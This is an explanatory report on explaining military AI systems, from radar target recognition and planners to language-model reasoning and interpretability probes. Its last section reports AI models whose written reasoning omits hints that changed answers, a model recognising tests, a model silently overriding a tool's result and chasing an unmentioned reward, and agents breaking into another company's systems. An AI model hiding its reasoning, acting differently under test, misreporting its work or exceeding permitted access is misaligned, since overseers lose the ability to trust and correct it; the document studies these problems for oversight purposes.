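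Training on more radar data did not reduce reliance on the background either. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on the familiar scenes of ATRNet-STAR, four to six points higher than the original network. The two networks were about equally accurate on whole images, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference.

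Shaya's test requires only two extra training runs, and an army could ask suppliers for the results. It can also confirm suspicions that engineers form from heat maps. Engineers can then use attribution to check a repair. *IRASNet* (2024), for example, used SHAP to show that a network designed to suppress clutter relied mainly on the vehicle and its shadow.

There is less evidence about infrared images. *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) gives examples in which models that process both images and text answered a question about an infrared image correctly but gave shapes or headlight reflections, rather than heat, as the reason. The models wrote these reasons as text, so they don't establish what produced the answers. *From transparency to trust* (2026) outlines a doctoral project on explaining defence detectors that combine infrared and colour images, but reports no results yet.

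### Testing whether a heat map is faithful

A common test of a heat map is to delete pixels in order of their supposed importance and plot the model's score as it falls. If the map is faithful, the score should drop quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. The insertion test instead starts from a degraded image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is better.

A more basic check is to replace the network's learned numbers with random ones and make the map again. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes research in which some methods produced similar maps for the trained and the randomised network. The randomised network contains no information about launchers, so a map that barely changes can't be showing what the trained one learned. Such methods may mostly be tracing the outlines of objects. This failure is especially misleading because the truck's outline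 is what an analyst would hope to see highlighted.

Deletion tests have the same weakness as covering patches, because they also feed the network unnatural images. The choice of replacement pixels matters too. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the insertion test starts from a blurred image while the deletion test sets pixels to zero, so a map could do well on one and badly on the other. Klotz and colleagues compared ten measures of explanation quality on three sets of aerial and satellite images. Measures of whether maps stayed stable under small changes or responded to randomisation were more reliable than deletion-style measures. Klotz and colleagues also cite a review of about 200 publications on explaining such images, of which only 16 measured explanation quality numerically. Most of the others relied on people's judgement of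 the maps.

Heat maps that pass validation in one setting may fail in another. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) tested D-RISE on two sets of driving videos. D-RISE's faithfulness scores depended on how strongly the detector responded to the pedestrian, and differed between the two sets even when the responses were equally strong. An army that validated its heat maps on desert images would therefore need to validate them again on city images before using them in a city.

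### Similar training examples

Another way to explain a label is to show the training images that most resemble the new image. The network converts every image into a list of numbers, and the software finds the training images whose lists are closest to the new image's. An analyst who sees the truck beside five launchers, all parked on concrete, may notice the concrete more readily than in a heat map. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's presentation on DARPA's research, describes a variant for scans of collapsed lungs, which selects the examples that would best teach a person why the algorithm made its decision.

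Examples can also reveal that the system has no suitable reference image for comparison. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network was trained on 30 vehicle types from both a shallow and a steep viewing angle, and on ten others only from the shallow one. When tested on those ten from the steep angle, it identified 9% of the images correctly and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30 types, so a user would have seen a wrong name rather than "unknown". Shaya proposes comparing the viewing angle of each new image with that of the nearest reference image for each candidate type, and sending the case to an analyst if the difference is large. This check needs only records that the army already has.

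An early method, *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018), had software make the comparison. It took a network's top three or five guesses for an image and found the patch that most supported each guess. A second network, trained on such patches from correctly classified images, then judged how typical each patch was of its supposed class. If the patch for the second guess was much more typical than the patch for the first, the answer could change. In a test on 100 variants of aircraft, this raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% according to Turek, or to 89.1% according to Bargal and colleagues. But a patch can be typical of the training images and still be irrelevant. If nearly all the launchers in those images stood on concrete, a patch of concrete would be judged typical of launchers.

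### Descriptions in human terms

A heat map that highlights the ground doesn't show whether the network responded to its colour, its texture or a shadow. Concept-based methods test for features that people can name, such as concrete. A tester collects images with and without concrete, then finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. The tester shifts the numbers for a launcher image in that direction and records whether the launcher score rises. If it rises for most launcher images, the network probably relies on something like concrete.

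In a 2022 paper cited by *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), Julius Adebayo and colleagues warned that after-the-fact explanations may fail to detect a spurious correlation that nobody already knows about. A tester therefore has to suspect that the model is using concrete as a cue before an explanation can be trusted to reveal it.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, consider heat maps too labour-intensive for testers, who would have to interpret large numbers of them by hand. Their method groups test images by the surroundings they show, uses a language model to describe each group in five words, and reports the classifier's accuracy on each group. With photographs of dogs, it found a small group of blurred, cluttered pictures on which accuracy was 71%, compared with 90% overall.

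The method was much less useful on 289 images of military vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. Its groups largely matched the videos. The classifier was right only 44% of the time on the worst group, and nearly all the images in that group came from one low-quality video. The method's description of the group was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", which doesn't mention the poor quality. Alblas and colleagues concluded that the existing records of the videos would have provided the same information. They suspect the method did worse partly because military vehicles are rarer than dogs in the data such models learn from, and partly because the vehicles' surroundings vary less.

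### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes what change in the input would have changed the output. In the example above, suppose the system nominates anything that scores at least 0.55. If the truck were somewhere else, it would score 0.50 and drop off the list. If a vehicle of a different shape were in the same place, it would score 0.60 and stay on the list. These counterfactuals show the officer that location alone is enough for a nomination, which the Shapley values did not make obvious.

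Counterfactuals are harder to produce for photographs. Any altered image that receives a different label counts as one, but *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) explains that a good one stays close to the original. Replacing a truck with a cow would change the label without explaining anything. The closest counterfactual can also be useless if people can't see how it differs from the original. Some methods therefore search among the realistic images that a second, generative model can produce.

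*X-Fake* (2024) applies this approach to simulated radar images. It takes a simulation that an evaluation network has rated as poor and finds the smallest change that would improve the rating. The difference between the two images shows an engineer which details were unrealistic. For target recognition, the image generator could be a weak point. If its training images showed launchers only on concrete, it might not be able to generate a convincing one on grass, and the analyst would never see the most informative comparison.

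### Models built to be interpretable

Developers can build a model that people can follow instead of explaining an opaque network afterwards. The points system for trucks described earlier is one example, but it needs inputs such as the truck's length, and a photograph consists only of pixels. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network, which learns patterns from data, with explicit rules and facts. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (Hagos and Rawat, 2024) argues for their military use, though it surveys the field rather than testing a system.

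*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) describes feeding a neural network's output into a logic engine that detects events unfolding over time and space. The US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence sponsored the research. A rule might identify launch preparations if a truck stops and then raises its tubes. An officer could read and question that rule, but would still have to trust that the network had correctly recognised the raised tubes.

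*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) presents a method intended to make more of the recognition process itself understandable. The method converts a radar network's internal features into components that correspond to physical sources of reflection, then bases its prediction on a weighted sum of these components. It recognised targets accurately on four datasets. In principle, an analyst could see whether the most heavily weighted reflections came from the vehicle or from the ground.

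Rules can also identify a network's mistakes. In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) used a network that gives each vehicle a general label and a specific one. If it labels something both a tank and a BM-30, a rocket launcher, at least one label is wrong. Their method learns such rules from data, in a form people can read. On 9,444 images of military vehicles, it detected errors with 84.08% balanced accuracy (which weights errors and correct answers equally), compared with 80.10% for an opaque network trained for the same job. Retraining the original network to follow the learned rules raised its accuracy on specific types from 54.35% to 62.43%.

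That still leaves more than a third of the specific labels wrong. The rules also don't explain how the network recognises a tank, and labels can be consistent without being correct. If the network calls a fuel tanker "self-propelled artillery" and "BM-30", the two labels break no rule about the hierarchy. People also have to decide which conditions the rules may refer to. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (2025), which develops the theory behind this approach, notes that designing those conditions was the main task for human experts in earlier work.

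### When the sensor is deceived

An explanation can trace a label back to the image, but it can't establish that the image shows what is really there. If an enemy builds a wooden decoy truck with realistic tubes, a faithful heat map may highlight the tubes. The map would accurately show what the network relied on, but it would also make the analyst more confident in a false target. An infrared camera might help more, because a wooden truck has no warm engine.

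Networks can also be fooled by image changes that would not fool a person. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes experiments in which slightly modified images led networks to classify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. Explanations can be manipulated too. An analyst therefore has reason to want evidence from a separate source even when the label and the explanation agree.

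### Proxies and missing goals

Attribution, examples and counterfactuals can help expose a specification gap when the system's objective depends on a proxy in its input. They reveal the proxy but not why the system relies on it. Location could get a Shapley value of 0.45 because the people who labelled the training data had called every truck at a known launch site a launcher, which would make location part of the goal they gave the system. It could get the same value if the labels were correct but most of the launchers in the data happened to be at such sites. Someone would have to examine the labels to know which had happened.

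None of these methods can highlight a factor that was never in the input. The system in the example scores a truck using only its shape and location. A family sheltering in the warehouse next to the truck has no effect on the score, so the family gets no Shapley value and appears in no counterfactual. The explanation still looks complete, because the values for shape and location add up to 0.80, the whole rise in the score. A list of the system's inputs would give the officer a better chance of noticing that civilians are not among them.

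## Explaining plans and learned tactics

An analyst who doubts an image label can look at the photograph again, but a plan depends on events that haven't happened yet. If a planning program recommends moving a company to a ridge, the recommendation is based on predictions about where the enemy will go, how many vehicles will survive and what the company could do next. A heat map might show that the ridge affected the recommendation, but not whether the program predicted that the company would win a fight there or avoid one.

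Planners trained by reinforcement learning compress all these predictions into one number. For each action *a* available in a situation *s*, many such programs estimate a value, Q, which is the total reward they can expect if they take that action and then follow their usual policy:

Q(*s*, *a*) = expected value of (*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …)

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. The program takes the action with the highest Q. If the ridge has a Q of 55 and the valley road has 45, an officer can tell that the planner ranks the ridge higher, but not why.

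### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition splits this number into named parts. Developers divide the reward into types, such as ground taken and vehicles lost, and the program learns a separate Q for each type *c*. Because the rewards add up, so do the values:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ Q_c(*s*, *a*)

Software explains why the planner chose the ridge over the road by subtracting one set of parts from the other. The numbers below are illustrative.

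| Component | Ridge | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground taken | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Enemy vehicles destroyed | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| Own vehicles lost | −25 | −10 | −15 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | +10 |

The planner's choice gains more ground but brings heavier losses. An officer who thinks each lost vehicle should count double can recalculate the scores, which puts the road ahead by 35 to 30. This result is only an estimate, because a planner with different weights would also make different moves later.

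Unlike most heat maps, these parts are faithful to how the program decides, since it chooses the action with the highest sum. They can still be wrong as predictions. Researchers first split rewards this way to speed up learning, according to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which also found that an agent in a simulated driving task learned about as well with a split reward as without one.

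Developers usually have to choose the reward components before training (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). If they choose too many, the explanation becomes less useful (*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives this job to a language model, which rewrites the reward function's code to return each component separately, along with a list of names. Software can check that the components still add up to the original reward, but checking that the names are accurate is harder. For example, a component called "mission effectiveness" might include points for cutting off a city's electricity.

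*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the expected reward by time instead of by type. For the ridge, this could show whether the 60 points for ground would come in the next hour or mostly the next day, when the forecast is less reliable.

### Asking why A and not B

A *contrastive* question asks why a system recommended one option instead of another. In the munitions factory example, the system preferred option A, a strike that would also damage a hospital, to option B. Reward decomposition explains this choice accurately but unhelpfully. The objective's only term is the chance of destroying the factory, which is 0.92 for A and 0.85 for B. Nothing looks wrong in the explanation because the objective has no term for civilian harm, so no negative value for it appears.

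Developers could split the 0.92 further, into 0.60 for destroying the factory outright and 0.32 for letting it burn down. An alert officer might then wonder why firefighters would save so little, but could not learn about a hospital from either number.

A counterfactual query can expose the problem. The officer asks the software to remove the hospital from its model of the district and recompute with everything else unchanged. Fire crews then respond normally, and option A's chance of success falls to 0.80. Option B does not affect the hospital, so it stays at 0.85 and now ranks first. The officer can now see that A ranked first only because it would damage the hospital.

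Removing a hospital from the model to see how the plan changes works well if the planner contains an explicit simulation that software can rerun. A neural network that turns a map directly into a score is harder to test this way, because a map with a blank space where the hospital stood may be unlike anything in its training data. The method also requires the model to represent the hospital separately, so it can't be used if the planner learned only that fires in the district tend to burn longer after large strikes.

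The greater difficulty is knowing which question to ask, since an officer would already have to suspect that the plan depends on the hospital. Software could instead remove each building in turn and report any whose removal changes the recommendation. For ten options and 500 buildings, this would take 5,000 recalculations, which may be feasible with a fast simulation. But suppose that option A would also damage a school, and that damage to either building alone would draw away the fire crews. Removing just one of them would leave the score at 0.92, so the search would report neither building. Testing every pair as well would add 124,750 combinations for each option.

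A simpler approach is to remove every site on the "no strike" list at once and see whether the ranking changes. Nobody then has to guess how a hospital might contribute to burning down a factory. This query would miss ordinary homes, which usually aren't listed, so a second query could set all civilian harm to zero.

Counterfactual queries can also reveal which factors a planner ignores. If the planner gives an infrared-guided weapon the same score under a clear sky and under thick cloud, it probably does not account for the weather.

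### Summaries of a learned policy

A *policy summary* shows testers how a planner behaves in selected situations, often as short clips. One common rule selects the moments when the choice of action matters most, measured by the difference in expected return (Q) between the best and worst actions. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* combines such clips with the reward components, so that a viewer sees what the agent did and which part of the reward favoured it.

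The selection rule can miss important choices because it relies on the agent's own Q-values. A planner with no term for civilian harm might give nearly the same Q-value to a route through a crowded market and a route along an empty road. The rule would then leave that choice out of the summary as unimportant. Testers therefore need to add other situations, preferably ones that lawyers and commanders have chosen.

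### Saliency maps against reward bars

Researchers at Oregon State University, funded by DARPA, tested whether such explanations help people who are not AI experts (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*). They built a simple strategy game in which an agent controlled a tank and had to attack one of four quadrants each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damage to itself or its friends. The 124 participants had never taken an AI course, though most had played strategy games.

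One group of participants saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, heat maps of which game features affected the agent's estimates. A third saw the game with reward bars, one for each of six components of Q, and a fourth saw the game with both the maps and the bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move before seeing it and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

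Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. The reward bars exposed a flaw that the maps did not. They showed large expected penalties for hitting friendly forts, even when the agent was attacking an enemy. During training, the agent had sometimes made random moves and hit its own side, and its estimates still allowed for such moves after they had stopped. Eight participants noticed this. All of them had seen the bars, but they made up only about one in eight of those who had.

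Predictions were much less consistent. At one decision, everyone who had only reward bars guessed wrong, apparently because they didn't realise how much the agent's own health mattered. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Some people with both tried to use everything they had seen, while people with neither used a simple rule, such as "attack the weakest enemy", which happened to work. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Nobody seemed to get better at predicting during the game.

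*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a later review of this research, suggested that people may struggle to form a coherent picture of an agent that has no model of its world. The first agent had learned only how valuable each move was, so the researchers built another, for a game based on StarCraft II, that predicted the game's next states and searched a tree of possible futures. Eleven students saw this tree, and eleven others saw an explanation without predicted futures. The students who saw the tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the other group. However, the tree also gave them more to comment on, and their comments weren't necessarily correct.

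### After-Action Review for AI

The Oregon State researchers noticed that participants had to invent their own way of studying an explanation while also trying to understand it. The US Army's after-action review, in use since the 1970s, was a method the researchers could adapt. In these reviews, soldiers discuss what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why.

*After-Action Review for AI* has seven steps. A facilitator defines the rules of the domain and explains the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen, and an assessor identifies what happened, describes why, and records what they have learned. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions together.

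Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure on 65 people who had played strategy games but had no AI training. They all watched the same StarCraft II agent lose a game and examined the same tree of predicted futures at two decisions. The tree contained ten naturally occurring flaws, some of which the researchers exaggerated because people in pilot tests could hardly find them. In one, the agent predicted that a building would produce two units in a round, although the rules allow only one. In another, it gave one move a 0.1% chance of winning and a nearly identical move more than 99%.

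Both groups predicted the agent's next move and then said what it had done. The 33 people using the procedure also had to explain why they thought it did that and say what they would change. They had to finish each branch of the tree before starting the next, and could label the problems they found.

| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
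| Share of the ten flaws found (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a flaw (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant. With the procedure, the share of flaws that people found roughly tripled. Khanna and colleagues write that people using it were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. Participants also spent significantly longer on the task, which may account for some of the gain, although they did not report a significantly heavier workload.

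Even with the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of the flaws. They had up to 40 minutes per decision, and the researchers had told them that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems. An officer with two minutes and no such warning would probably do worse. The procedure is therefore better suited to testers, who can work through old decisions before a planner enters service.

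Many of the flaws were also impossible under the rules of the game, so a careful player could recognise them from the tree alone. Option A for the munitions factory contains no such contradiction, since its 92% is correct. The step most likely to help there is asking what was supposed to happen. A reviewer who had written down "destroy the factory and keep civilian deaths below five" could compare that limit with the plan's expected 40. The experiment did not test whether people can find a mistaken objective this way.

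### Displays for controlling uncrewed vehicles

Other researchers have studied what an operator should see while a mission is under way. Many of them use a model called *situation awareness-based agent transparency*, which divides the information into three levels. For the munitions factory, a display might show:

- **Level 1**, the goal and the proposed action: destroy the factory by hitting its munitions store.
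- **Level 2**, the reasoning: the explosion may start a fire, and fire crews will be busy at the hospital.
- **Level 3**, the projected outcome and its uncertainty: a 92% chance of success, if the estimate of the fire crews' response is right.

Level 2 would give the officer the fact that matters if the designers included it. A display whose only stated reasoning was "secondary fire likely" would also count as level 2.

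*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports tests of two such interfaces, one for infantry working with a ground robot and one for an operator managing a mixed team of robotic vehicles through a software agent. As transparency increased, people and agents performed better together, and trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that adding information about uncertainty to a display did not increase trust any further. This may be appropriate, because such information should make people trust a doubtful recommendation less. The extra information also did not necessarily make operators feel busier.

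In a more recent series of experiments, designed with advice from Australian defence staff, people choose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission. They weigh each vehicle's capabilities, such as fuel consumption, and allow for conditions that affect them. A software adviser recommends Plan A, and the person either accepts it or chooses Plan B. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), the adviser was right 75% of the time. The less transparent display showed how heavily the adviser weighted each capability, and the more transparent one also showed how it had made its calculations. People were better at deciding when to accept the advice if they saw the calculations, but telling them how confident the adviser was did not help. A likely reason is that people who see a low confidence score know to be careful but don't know what to check.

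Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the recommendation from the information behind it. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had expected the information to help most when people had no recommendation. People without one seemed to study the information more closely, but this did not improve their choices. Perhaps a recommendation made the information easier to use by giving people a specific claim to check. If so, an army can't simply remove the recommendation and expect officers to reason better from the same data.

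The participants in these laboratory tasks are often students. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) studied letting operators choose how much information to see, and the 73 participants in its first experiment were undergraduates who each completed 150 missions. The task also leaves out the specification gap. Each mission's written statement was included for realism and had no bearing on which vehicle was best, so participants could not discover that the adviser had misunderstood the mission. The experiments provide valuable evidence that people can use a display to catch a bad calculation, but they do not test whether people can catch a mistaken goal.

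### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested planning aids with its battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle. In a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software companies spend two weeks building tools alongside the people who will use them. The second trial, in July 2025, covered choosing a weapon for each target.

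In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* (2025), Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all ten were usable. His example of something the software failed to consider was a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Any experienced battle manager would know to ask about cloud, so this mistake is much easier to catch than the one in the factory case.

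The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Even so, it could give people many more bad options to reject. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. About 70% of the recommendations from one tool, which may have come from one of these companies, were valid, though one correction to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, 300 options would include about 90 bad ones.

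The tools ranked their options, so nobody had to read all 300. They often gave reasons for the ranking too, which made battle managers more confident in their decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The published results don't show whether the reasons helped anyone reject a bad option.

The third trial asked for complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best tools took less than a minute and 97% of their plans were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. These figures compare the best software with people's overall performance, and a viable plan may not be what the commander wanted. The trial also doesn't show that the companies had solved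 the problem with cloud, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

In May 2026, the Air Force linked three kinds of tool. The first identified objects, the second matched weapons and other capabilities to them, and the third generated courses of action. One captain said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Linking tools makes their output harder to explain. If the first tool mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher, the third can still accurately explain why its plan is the best way to destroy a launcher. An officer would have to trace the error through software from three companies.

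Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (2026) reports that the rules of engagement changed during a later trial while the scenario was running. Staff can use a counterfactual query to check whether the planner has taken such a change into account. If a commander lowers the number of civilian deaths that a strike may risk, staff can rerun the planner on the same problem, first with the old limit and then with the new one. If a plan that breaks the new limit still ranks first in the second run, the planner's objective does not reflect the change.

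## Explaining language models: stated reasoning and internal activity

Staff can rerun a planner that contains an explicit simulation, but a language model that drafts plans may have no simulation to rerun. It can readily provide a *chain of thought* instead, which is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. If an officer asks it to compare the two strikes on the munitions factory, it might write that option A is better because the stored shells will explode. Anyone can read this explanation in seconds, but it helps the officer only if the model's answer depended on the stored shells.

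### Testing stated reasoning with planted hints

Researchers usually don't know what produced a model's answer, so they test whether its stated reasoning is faithful by adding a possible influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option D. If the answer changes to D, the hint probably changed it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. The score is the percentage of changed answers whose reasoning does so. For example, if a hint changes 80 answers out of 200 and the reasoning mentions it in 20 of those 80 cases, the score is 25%. The score leaves out the other 120 questions because the hint may have had no effect on them.

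Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the best-known results in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) calls this the most comprehensive evaluation up to that point, but notes that such studies had each covered at most four models. It extends the test to families of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

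The evaluation group METR replied in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative even if it fails this test. A model can copy a professor's answer without any intermediate steps, so it can use the hint without mentioning it. When METR made the hints hard to decode, the model nearly always wrote out the decoding in its reasoning. On this view, written reasoning is least reliable about simple influences and most reliable about difficult calculations. Option A's advantage depends on a chain of effects linking the hospital, the fire crews and the burning factory, so a model that worked this out would probably have to write some of it down. A bias towards whichever option the commander mentioned first would require no intermediate steps and might never appear in the text.

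### Where these results stand in 2026

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests each reasoning step separately, counting it as necessary if the answer changes without it. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks but 24% on a set of medical questions. Some of the low scores may reflect easy tasks, such as judging whether a piece of text is positive or negative, which a capable model can do without written steps.

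An army could run both tests on its own planning tool without access to the model's internals. It could add a remark that the general prefers option A and check whether the tool's stated reasoning mentions the general. It could also delete the sentence about exploding shells. If the tool still ranked option A first, that sentence probably did not determine the ranking.

The tests can give different results for the same model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* credits DeepSeek R1 with genuine faithfulness, although R1's text left out most of the hints in the 2025 study. Both results can be right, because every written step may affect the answer while the text may still omit another factor that affects it. That omission is the bigger problem for an officer looking for a specification gap. The officer may also see less text than the researchers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026)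 examines how the reasoning text of open-weight models diverges from their final answers. A screen that shows only the answer may therefore hide a warning in the reasoning text.

METR's argument depends on models needing written text to solve hard problems, and they now need it less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2025 percentages can't serve as estimates for a current system because developers have since replaced the models they describe, but this trend gives little reason to expect improvement.

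Written reasoning is still worth saving. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Outside investigators later worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, and their report does not include its internal activity. Someone investigating a military strike could also have to rely on the text if the army had kept it but no longer had the model.

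### Probes

As a language model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into long lists of numbers called *activations*. *Mechanistic interpretability* research explains a model's behaviour from this internal activity, without having to rely on what the model writes about itself.

To detect an unstated goal from a model's internal activity, researchers would have to find activity that represents a consideration missing from the written reasoning, then show that changing that activity changes the recommendation. The second step is necessary because a pattern for "hospital" that appears while the model compares strikes may mean only that the word was on the map.

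A *probe* is the simplest tool. It takes an activation *h* and computes a score from it:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from labelled examples. Testers might collect 500 plans that succeed partly by harming civilians and 500 that don't, then fit the weights so that the harmful plans score high. If the probe then gave option A a high score while the text mentioned only exploding shells, the testers would have a reason to investigate.

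Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes pick up correlations, which the model may not use, and that they need carefully chosen data. If the harmful plans in the training set mentioned hospitals more often, the probe could learn to detect mentions of hospitals instead of harm. To prevent this, the testers would have to add plans that mention hospitals only as places to avoid. Henry, who builds probes, writes that his detect the presence of concepts, not intent. He also cites a 2021 finding that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to encode one simple concept, but that the pattern did not hold on a different dataset.

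*Steering* can show whether a represented concept affects behaviour. Researchers add a direction to the model's activations as it runs, or subtract one, and see what changes. Henry describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had taken no harmful action in 100 scenarios designed to elicit one. In more than 80% of them, its output had mentioned that the scenario might be a test. Anthropic's researchers found directions linked to this recognition and steered the model away from them. Some were simply the difference between activations for "fictional scenario" and "real scenario". The steered model mentioned tests less often. It took harmful actions in 0 to 5% of cases under most settings, and in up to 8 or 9% with some directions. Random directions had neither effect.

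Anthropic did not interpret this as a hidden plan, and even the steered model behaved no worse than its predecessor. The original score of zero matters to a military buyer because an acceptance trial that is easy to recognise as one may overstate how well the system will behave in use.

### Sparse features

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* are an attempt to discover a model's concepts without such a list. They approximate each activation as a sum of learned directions:

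*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Training pushes most of the weights *f* to zero, so that a few directions account for each activation. Each direction *d* is called a *feature*. A researcher or another language model reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and names it, for example, "overstretched emergency services". If that feature were active while the model compared the two strikes, and setting it to zero made the model rank option B first, that would be good evidence that the recommendation depended on the fire crews.

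A dictionary's list of features is fixed once training ends, so a goal that has no feature of its own can't show up. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap try to avoid training a dictionary by using the model's own neurons. They found that these neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Another recent tool, the J-lens, reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, though they present this finding as preliminary.

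### Translating activations into text

The newest tools describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error:

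error = average of ‖*h* − reconstruction of *h*‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate. The Anthropic researchers' tools explained 60 to 80% of the variation in activations, where 0% would mean guessing the average every time. The error formula does not require the description to be readable or true. The description stays readable largely because the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text.

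In one test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum using a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool's result was different. The translated activations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's, and a separate method supported this. The model's own answer was better in this case, but if a language model replaced a specialist program's casualty estimate with its own and said nothing, an officer would be approving a strike without knowing where the estimate came from.

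Another experiment comes closer to detecting an unstated goal. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the text translated from its activations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, so the text had captured something that affected its choice. The behaviour in this toy problem changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

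The descriptions also contain false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often right than specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring words. An analyst could therefore take a repeated theme of civilian casualties seriously but should ignore a stated number of deaths. The checks covered only claims about the input text, because nobody can look up the right answer for claims about the model's reasoning.

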